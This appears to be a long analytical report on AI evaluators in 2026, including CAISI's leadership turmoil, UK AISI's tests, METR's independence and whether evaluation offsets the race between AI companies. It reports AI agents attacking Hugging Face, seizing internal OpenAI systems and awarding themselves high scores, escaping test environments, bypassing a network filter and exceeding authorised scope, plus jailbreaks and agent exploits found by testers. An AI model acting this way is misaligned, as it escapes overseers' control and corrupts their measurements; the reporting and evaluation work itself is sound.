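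Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, got the job instead. He resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department hadn't mentioned this in April, when it told Mitchell that Fall would bring the leadership America needed to lead the world in evaluating frontier models. It's also odd to plan a three-month appointment without a successor ready.

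Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST three weeks earlier and kept that job. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but as of 8 November, almost 16 weeks later, Raman was still acting director, according to the Associated Press.

Christiano had also given up running CAISI's safety work by then, but he remained an adviser. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* still described him as a technology adviser to the US government in September.

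### The White House and the missing reports

CAISI was also losing control of its work as its directors left. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly called for 90 days. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would build a classified test of cyber abilities and decide which models were advanced enough to qualify. The head of the NSA would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

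A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

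There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model helped testers break into a power company's network would help people who want to do the same. But CAISI could leave out the dangerous details, as it presumably had before, so this doesn't explain a pause on all reports. Secrecy also makes less sense for tests of political bias. Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's own AI plan had called for CAISI to study these and, where appropriate, publish its findings.

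The pause drew objections from both parties. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator argues that published findings help AI research as a whole and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He supports a role for the NSA but wants it to work with CAISI. The Kimi K3 assessment still appeared on NIST's website in July, but by November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

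For people mainly worried about loss of control, the choice of test may matter more than the secrecy. The order's classified test covers cyber abilities, which the NSA knows well. Few people at the NSA or the Treasury have spent their careers on the separate question of whether a model would deceive its developers or resist correction.

#### Closer to the president

In September Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. As a result, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Clayton had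 called the technology a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The Force's other named members come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

Eight days later, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross was also one of the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing.

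Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff could change or bury findings that the AI industry disliked. Others hoped, plausibly, that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. CAISI had been sidelined for months, and the White House had left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for reporting software weaknesses across government. But if the centre doesn't publish anything, the public can't tell whether it has gained influence or is just doing what the White House wants.

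When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By then, the centre he used to work for was no longer helping the public judge developers that way.

### UK AISI under Irving and Leung

Irving joined UK AISI in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. Leung is its chief technology officer. Ministers renamed this institute too, in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security" and dropping bias and free speech from its remit. The change didn't disrupt its leadership the way Washington's changes did. Irving had left by August 2026, but he left to cofound an alignment research organisation, and Leung stayed.

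#### Paying for alignment research

UK AISI funds research on alignment itself, which CAISI mostly doesn't. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each and for computing power. The institute was trying to attract mathematicians, economists and others who had never worked on AI safety.

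Irving also kept working on a flaw in debate that Barnes had found at OpenAI, which was that an AI could win with a long argument that hid an error. In 2025 he and two coauthors proposed a version in which one AI breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. To win, the first AI must show that a particular estimate is wrong. It can't do this if it doesn't know where the error in its own argument is, so a confusing argument no longer helps it.

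The proof assumes, among other things, that small changes in those estimates don't overturn the final answer, which may not be true of many real arguments. The funding is harder to judge. Sixty projects is a lot for a small field, but most had only months to run before the end of 2026, and alignment research often takes years to produce useful results.

#### The 32-step network attack

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a practice network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The range imitates a company's network, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over. UK AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Such a test shows much more about a model's ability than a set of separate puzzles, because an attacker must remember what it has found, choose a route and recover from mistakes.

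Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, just over halfway.

A model must be very reliable at each step to complete a long attack. If the steps of a 32-step attack were equally hard and independent, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would succeed at each step about 96% of the time (0.963^32 is about 0.3). Raising that to 99% would more than double its chance of finishing, to 72%. A fairly small improvement in a model can therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works.

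Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. METR's measurements suggest a similar level of ability. METR's curve would give Mythos Preview about a 45% chance on a 20-hour task, well inside that range, based on its 50% time horizon of 16 hours and the slope implied by its 80% horizon.

The more serious limitation is that the range had no security team and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it could not tell from this result whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. The result is better evidence about the many small organisations with poor security. An attacker who made five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that nobody noticed the earlier attempts.

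### How the two institutes compare

| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | £66 million a year |
| Staff | No published count; "tiny", according to the Associated Press | More than 100 technical staff |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with the main American developers; classified testing | Voluntary arrangements with developers; works with British security agencies |
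| Leadership in 2026 | One director removed, one resigned, then an acting director | Leung stayed; Irving left to found a research organisation |
| Publication | Officials ordered a pause in June | Still published the results of major tests |
| Political exposure | Senior staff moving to the White House | Part of a ministry; Leung also advises the prime minister |

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, although nearly all the leading AI companies are American. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. AI companies can offer researchers several times that salary, so CAISI has to attract people who care about the work or want the access. It is harder to promise either when the director may be gone within four days.

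CAISI is in a stronger position than UK AISI in one respect, because the American government has legal powers over American companies that Britain lacks. It used those powers in June. UK AISI depends on foreign companies finding its tests useful. They have so far, partly because its staff are good at finding weaknesses that the companies would prefer to learn about from a friendly government before hackers discover them.

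Neither institute can be independent of politics, because ministers decide its budget and remit. Leung's second job is a mild version of the problem that worries CAISI's critics, because she works on testing AI while advising a prime minister who also wants AI to help the economy grow. But it matters more that UK AISI has kept publishing results that are awkward for AI companies, including companies whose investment in Britain the government wants.

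### Have the tests delayed or changed a release?

Tests by both institutes have led companies to change their products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for a user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

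Anthropic reported the same month that the two institutes had found ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons. One, a "universal" jailbreak that works on many different requests, led Anthropic to redesign part of the system. Reporting this cooperation makes the companies look responsible, but they also admitted to specific flaws. These discoveries are the clearest benefits of the institutes' work so far.

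It's much harder to find a release that either institute delayed. The best-known delay of 2026 began on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government did not publish the order, but CIO Dive reports that it followed a warning from Amazon that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that less powerful models had the same weakness.

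CAISI's researchers later tested the safeguards with and without a new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour Amazon had found. They agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

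CAISI's opinion may have helped to end the suspension. However, Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick gave other reasons: Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. If CAISI really thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its tests also gave little support to the ban. Because the institute's reports are on hold, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of what CAISI found.

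That same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited access to approved partners at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". CAISI may have tested the model first, but Sobhan doesn't connect the request to any test, and the government was already alarmed about how such models could help hackers.

A test could also delay a release without anyone outside knowing. If CAISI warned a company privately in March and the company spent April fixing the problem, the public would see only a model that came out in May. This could have happened in any of the many evaluations that CAISI has never published, so the institutes' effect could be larger than it appears from the public cases. It could also be smaller, since a company might have found the same flaws without them. The institutes could resolve some of this uncertainty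 by publishing, after each release, what they had found and what the company had changed.

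## Money, staff and board seats: how independent are these bodies?

Companies and officials keep secret much of the evidence that evaluators see, so the public has to decide how far to trust the evaluators. Many of them used to work for the companies they now study and still depend on those companies for access. Since September 2026, Christiano has also helped oversee OpenAI.

### METR's money

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR also lists funding from foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR says it has never taken money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed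 by employees of frontier AI companies.

The rule about employees probably costs METR a good deal in donations, since people who work on frontier AI are among the most likely to care about measuring its dangers. But a donor with Anthropic shares could lose money if METR published something damaging about Anthropic, so the rule removes an obvious reason to doubt METR's independence.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but that doesn't fully address the concern about investors, who can own part of an AI company without working there. Some of METR's money also comes through pooled funds, which combine gifts from many people. Some facts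 about its finances may not be public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with AI companies among the subjects that staff sort into six levels of confidentiality.

METR doesn't charge for its risk assessments, but it accepts free tokens from AI companies in amounts it calls "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If it raised more donations, it could buy the tokens it needs for public models. Money wouldn't get it access to unreleased models or a company's internal records, so a company that resented a report could hurt METR badly by withholding that access, even if it had never paid METR.

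METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in each company assessment. For example, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR disclosed in its summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation that it had worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to discount a finding, but METR still needs Anthropic's goodwill for future evaluations.

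### Who funds the others

AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. METR refuses donations of this kind. Brundage defended AVERI's donors as "people who know where the bodies are buried" and who want more accountability.

He has a point, because people who wanted weak audits would be unlikely to fund a campaign for audits strong enough to support a treaty. An employee could still prefer a standard that their own employer would pass easily and its rivals wouldn't. AVERI doesn't issue verdicts on individual companies, but a lenient standard could weaken every audit that used it.

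AVERI's other funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Brundage expects insurers to push AI companies towards audits, so an insurer may have a commercial interest in AVERI's success. He told Kahn that investors might also push for audits, since a listed AI company that had skipped them could face lawsuits if a failure sank its share price. Ralston also gives to METR, an overlap that suggests the field has few donors.

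It is less clear who funds ARC and the AI Futures Project. For both, capture by industry seems a smaller worry than the opposite problem, that a group raising money to prevent an AI catastrophe benefits when people expect one. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Gizmodo raised this about AI safety organisations in general, though it thought it would be cynical to stop there.

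Kokotajlo could lose money if his campaign to delay superintelligence by a decade succeeds. He risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement, and if he still owns them, a delay would probably lower their value.

### People who move, and people who talk

Evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small group of people. Christiano's contacts at OpenAI and Anthropic made ARC's first tests easier to arrange. Karnofsky helped METR with the responsible scaling policy, then worked on Anthropic's. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for Redwood Research, now appears on METR's staff list. The US government has sometimes treated such connections as disqualifying. It reportedly removed Collin Burns from CAISI because of his ties to Anthropic.

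In October, AI companies were discussing two ways to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a competitor, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. Companies might have employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and might bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second precaution would also make each evaluator more dependent on one company and less able to compare it with others.

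Talking informally with outside evaluators can also be risky for staff. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

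OpenAI disputes this account, and any company may discipline people who leak its secrets. Outsiders can't tell which version is right. But if employees stop talking to evaluators they know, those evaluators lose much of the advantage of having worked in the industry.

### Christiano's seat at OpenAI

The committee Christiano joined, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, could at first only make recommendations to the full board, and its leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was supposed to examine (OpenAI, 2024). It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

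The OpenAI Foundation says that the committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", under a structure that followed year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that the committee has final authority over the release of new models. If that is right, Christiano and his colleagues can block a release, which METR can't do and CAISI couldn't do when he worked there full-time.

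The Foundation also holds a large stake in OpenAI. Delaying a valuable product could therefore reduce the wealth of the charity the committee's members help to run. Directors would feel that pressure even if they owned no shares.

Christiano kept his advisory post at CAISI but recuses himself from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Helping the government test Anthropic's or Google's models could give him, as an OpenAI director, access to competitors' secrets. Recusing himself from evaluations also means the government has lost one of its most experienced testers for the work it hired him to do. He still runs ARC, but the conflict there is smaller because ARC no longer evaluates companies' models.

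#### "Not on track"

In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote about the risk that a rapid acceleration in AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He did not think the industry, "including OpenAI, is currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

He expects that reaching an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. A single developer could still do a lot by improving its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risk. He also wants developers to agree on safety standards.

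New directors rarely say in public that the company they will oversee is failing at something this important. But Christiano added that he was not joining to endorse or criticize OpenAI's safety practices in particular. When he met journalists in October, he spoke about AI safety in general and did not discuss particular companies' decisions, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. This is normal because directors have to keep confidences, but it probably leaves the public with one fewer well-informed critic of OpenAI's specific choices.

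None of the committee's decisions since Christiano joined appear to be public. OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November, but Mother Jones's coverage does not connect the announcement to the committee or to him.

### His risk estimates and the Hinton Lectures

Some of Christiano's estimates include his guesses about how companies and governments will respond to the danger, while others assume that developers go as fast as they can.

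In a footnote to his statement, he put the "all-things-considered" risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. They imply that he expects the annual risk to rise. If control isn't lost in the first year, the risk over the following two is 1 − 0.85/0.96, or about 11.5%, which is nearly 6% a year.

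On 9–11 November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series cofounded by the researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the text that Christiano and Wiblin published, he begins by claiming there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His coin-flip estimate comes a little later and applies only if people build AI in the fastest and easiest way. He doesn't expect them to, so he hopes the real probability is much lower. A week later he gave more figures in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

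| Date in 2026 | What he was estimating | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% | All things considered |
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% | All things considered |
| 9 November | AI takeover within three years | "High", with no number | All things considered, with realistic policy responses |
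| 9 November | AI takeover, with no separate time limit | "Something like a coin flip" | The fastest and easiest development |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | "Significantly more than" 10% | Full speed, without precautions that would slow developers much |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | The current trajectory, without slowing down |

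Press reports sometimes omit the condition. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) presents the coin-flip estimate as the probability of a takeover in the next few years, more than three times his overall estimate for three years.

It's hard to tell how much more worried he became between September and November. His earlier 4% is closer to 1% in absolute terms but closer to 10% as a ratio, so the remark to Patel might describe the same belief. The second lecture gives a clearer sign. Infobae reports that in two months he had raised the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds, on evidence he called weak. If all the risk he estimated came from such an acceleration and nothing else had changed, his three-year figure would rise from 15% to 20%.

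One reason was mathematics, where he thought AI had made more progress in October than people had made in the previous decade. He sees machine learning as similar to mathematics, though messier and more limited by computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also cited a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by the time he spoke.

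Christiano's main example of the danger was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. During the same episode, the agents took over part of OpenAI's internal systems and gave themselves high scores. Christiano argued that this followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, and differed mainly because the agents had no ambition to take over completely and didn't see humans as obstacles. The comparison is disputable, since that ambition is a large part of what makes something a takeover attempt, but he was not protecting OpenAI from embarrassment.

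Christiano also told Patel that the companies should pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Zvi observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. So neither the board seat nor ARC's need for donations is likely to explain his alarm.

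### Anthropic chooses a business partner

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture, rather than METR or another nonprofit, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists tasks including testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to do this.

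That comes to at least $400 million a year between them, about 60 times what AVERI hoped to raise each year. That much money could train far more evaluators than nonprofits can afford. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the main problem with outside evaluation is who pays for it, and that evaluators need a viable business model.

But Accenture also makes money from Claude. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and their first joint product helps large companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty told the public that Claude was dangerous, it would hurt a product its parent company helps to sell. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is discussing a separate arrangement in which METR would do some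 embedded work with its own funds.

The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP reports their minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- The evaluator should take no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

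Accenture clearly fails the second condition. It seems to meet the first, and nothing public suggests that its fee depends on its findings, but an evaluator that hopes to keep a large client knows which findings the client would prefer. METR appears to meet all three conditions. Under the letter's conditions, an AI company could still pay an evaluator a fixed fee, much as other companies pay their auditors. Since 2002, US law has barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, a rule very close to the letter's second condition.

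Anthropic can fairly reply that Accenture won't be its only evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, that Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Accenture also knows how businesses use AI, which most AI safety researchers don't.

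Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Faculty, the evaluator with the largest commercial conflict, would also have the least freedom to publish if Anthropic's right of approval applies to it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between AI companies and the evaluators NPR interviewed, who work without uniform rules.

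### What they published when the findings were unwelcome

Close ties to a company could give evaluators knowledge that outsiders lack, or make them reluctant to criticise people they know and need. METR's dealings with Anthropic support the first view. Anthropic gave METR's staff inside access even after METR had criticised the company's February risk report. Because they had read the private version of the August report, the staff could tell that the public version understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Evaluators without ties to Anthropic might have noticed the same gap in the same documents, so this is better evidence for giving evaluators access than for choosing evaluators with friends at the company.

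A company about to sell shares may not mind a finding that its products are improving twice as fast, and the same finding would hardly surprise donors who worry about AI. Results that could disappoint both groups are a harder test of independence, and METR has published several, including the trial in which AI slowed developers down and the correction that lowered the strongest models' time horizons.

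The smaller groups have also published evidence against their own work. ARC's researchers reported that their type of method generally performed worse than a search for bad inputs, and the AI Futures Project reported that AI progress was slower than its best-known scenario predicted. AVERI hasn't faced a comparable test because it has no damaging findings about companies to publish or suppress.

Christiano's independence is less clear. Two months after joining the board, he told a public audience that OpenAI's agents had come close to rehearsing a takeover. He has not said publicly whether OpenAI's response was good enough, though he is now well placed to judge it.

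All of this evidence is biased in the companies' favour, because outsiders would not see a group quietly softening its conclusions, and companies can choose not to invite back a group that didn't soften them. The published criticisms rule out complete capture, but the groups may still avoid some disputes with the companies. CAISI is the clearest case of silence, but the reported order to stop publishing came from government officials, not an AI company.

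## Does this work offset the race between AI companies?

Even a fully independent evaluator can do too little good to offset the race between AI companies. If the companies founded by other former OpenAI staff brought dangerous AI a year closer, METR, ARC and the other organizations would need to have reduced the risk a great deal to make up for it, while a modest reduction would be enough if those companies hardly changed the pace. Nobody has measured either effect, but it is possible to estimate roughly how large one would have to be to cancel the other.

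### Did the spin-out labs speed up the race?

Most of the argument is about Anthropic, the only spin-out lab whose models rival OpenAI's best. Zarkesh (2026) makes the best-informed accusation in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026, and he now thinks the company has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and helping Chinese companies through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Worse, in his view, Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has held back cooperation.

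According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. People who believed the world was safer with Anthropic in front could easily justify each step. Zarkesh is a good witness to how Anthropic reasoned, but he saw OpenAI's and Google's reactions only from outside. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he quit in September that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

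Anthropic's chief executive gives a different account. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the company wanted to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. His argument depends on other companies being able to make powerful AI. If several can, removing Anthropic would remove its safety practices without ending the race. He also says good practices can spread through hiring. When job candidates accept an offer because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

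The early history supports his view. OpenAI's ChatGPT set off the contest between Google and Microsoft while only selected users could try Claude. The LessWrong post *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* considers a later case, Anthropic's main release of early 2024. It argues that the release was unlikely to make OpenAI bring out its next model sooner, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had improved OpenAI's alignment research and safety commitments. But it also argues that OpenAI might spend less on alignment than it would have with a larger lead.

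A rival to OpenAI might have appeared even without an argument over safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises a history of Anthropic's split from OpenAI by Keach Hagey, Sam Altman's biographer. She found plenty of evidence that Anthropic's founders were worried about safety, but also evidence of personal slights and a struggle over who controlled the language models. People with those grievances could have left to start an ordinary AI company.

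Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and that this encourages other companies to run both races. It could set the same example from second place. The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* takes a middle position: Anthropic shortens AI timelines "at least a little", mainly because rivals release products with less care when they fear a competitor will release first.

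Anthropic probably had a small effect on the pace before 2024. A small effect is harder to believe in 2026, when Anthropic has some of the strongest models and METR has found that it is improving them about twice as fast as before. Anthropic can't be responsible for all of today's race, though, because Google would have put pressure on OpenAI anyway.

### A break-even calculation

For the nonprofits and institutes to offset the race, they must have removed at least as much risk as the spin-out labs added. Only work that would not otherwise have happened counts. If somebody else would have run METR's tests a month later, METR deserves credit for one month. The labs, meanwhile, add risk by leaving people less time to prepare:

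risk added = months lost × the risk that a month of preparation would remove

Suppose the spin-out labs took away six months of preparation, and each month would have cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The labs would then have added 1.2 points. Christiano's subjective estimate of the three-year risk of losing control was 15%, so the nonprofits and institutes would have to remove 8% of that risk to offset the labs' effect. The six months and the 0.2 points are invented for illustration.

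Changing the invented numbers changes the answer enormously.

| Time lost | Value of a month (percentage points) | Risk to remove (percentage points) | Share of a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| One month | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3% |
| Six months | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8% |
| Six months | 0.42 | 2.5 | 17% |
| One year | 0.5 | 6 | 40% |

The value of 0.42 is based on an interpretation of something Amodei wrote. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. If that means 18 extra months would halve a 15% risk, each month lowers the risk by about 0.42 percentage points. Someone who accepts this should also think that any time the world lost because of Anthropic raised the risk considerably.

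Preparation is presumably worth more when the danger is greater. If a month of it removes a fixed share of the risk, the break-even stays at 8% whatever the starting risk. If a month instead removes 1.2 points regardless of the starting risk, the break-even falls to 2.4% at the 50% risk that Christiano gives for the fastest possible development.

The timing of the lost months also matters. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argued that most effective safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, because only then could they study realistic failures. On this view, losing a month in 2021 did little harm compared with losing one in late 2026, because researchers now have models that misbehave in revealing ways and little time to study them.

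Christiano's estimate for ARC, one of the few figures to set against all this, amounts to cutting the risk of a takeover by about 2%. Breaking even at 8% would take four efforts of that value, if their effects can be added together. That seems possible for METR, UK AISI and the others combined, though none has published a comparable estimate. Breaking even at 40% would take twenty such efforts, which is very hard to believe.

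### Better information

METR's clearest contribution is information, which lowers risk only if it leads somebody to act differently. The best example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, describes the attack as central to Amodei's September essay and takes its details from METR's investigation. The agents had sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed. Amodei cited the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Within 48 hours, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed his essay.

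But Amodei would have known about the attack without METR. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI announced in July that its agents were responsible. METR and Redwood added an outside account of what the agents had been trying to do, which is harder to dismiss than a company's description of its own accident. That may have made the essay more persuasive, but it probably isn't why he wrote it.

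METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic had a more visible effect on forecasts. Zvi made only minor changes to his own and was surprised that so many people found the report surprising, since staff at the companies had been saying much the same for months. Anyone who already believed the staff could learn only so much from it. The report was more useful to people who suspected the companies of hype, including many members of Congress. Zvi wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

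### Delay: what caused the pauses of 2026?

If this work delays a dangerous model, it directly restores some of the preparation time lost to the race. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down several times in 2026, but outside evaluators don't seem to have caused any of the delays on their own.

| Event | Most direct cause | Known part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pause some evaluations, summer | Incidents in which models broke out of test environments | Hugging Face detected one break-in; METR and Redwood investigated it later |
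| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, August | Followed the Hugging Face incident | METR and Redwood had been testing its monitoring system |
| OpenAI pauses more training, September | Incidents involving its agents | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its own tests and researchers | None known |
| Anthropic delays its next big training run, November | The company's own decision, which it called preventive | METR had reported on its acceleration 25 days earlier |

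The Associated Press reported that both companies paused the evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, which is a clear case of an incident causing a pause. The cause of the August pause is less clear. Axios reported that pause on 18 August, a week after METR and Redwood finished the pilot in which they found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Their findings might have strengthened the case for waiting, but OpenAI already had a very public reason to do so.

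In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company then paused other training that let its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead connected this pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. By either account, OpenAI was reacting to what its agents had done.

According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of safety concerns that its own researchers raised. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Less than three weeks earlier, Christiano had joined the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which reportedly has the final say over releases, but no public evidence connects him to the decision.

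Anthropic's training delay is the best candidate for a voluntary pause. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. It may extend the delay, but it is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on its successors. Despite his criticisms, Zarkesh considers the training delay a meaningful sacrifice.

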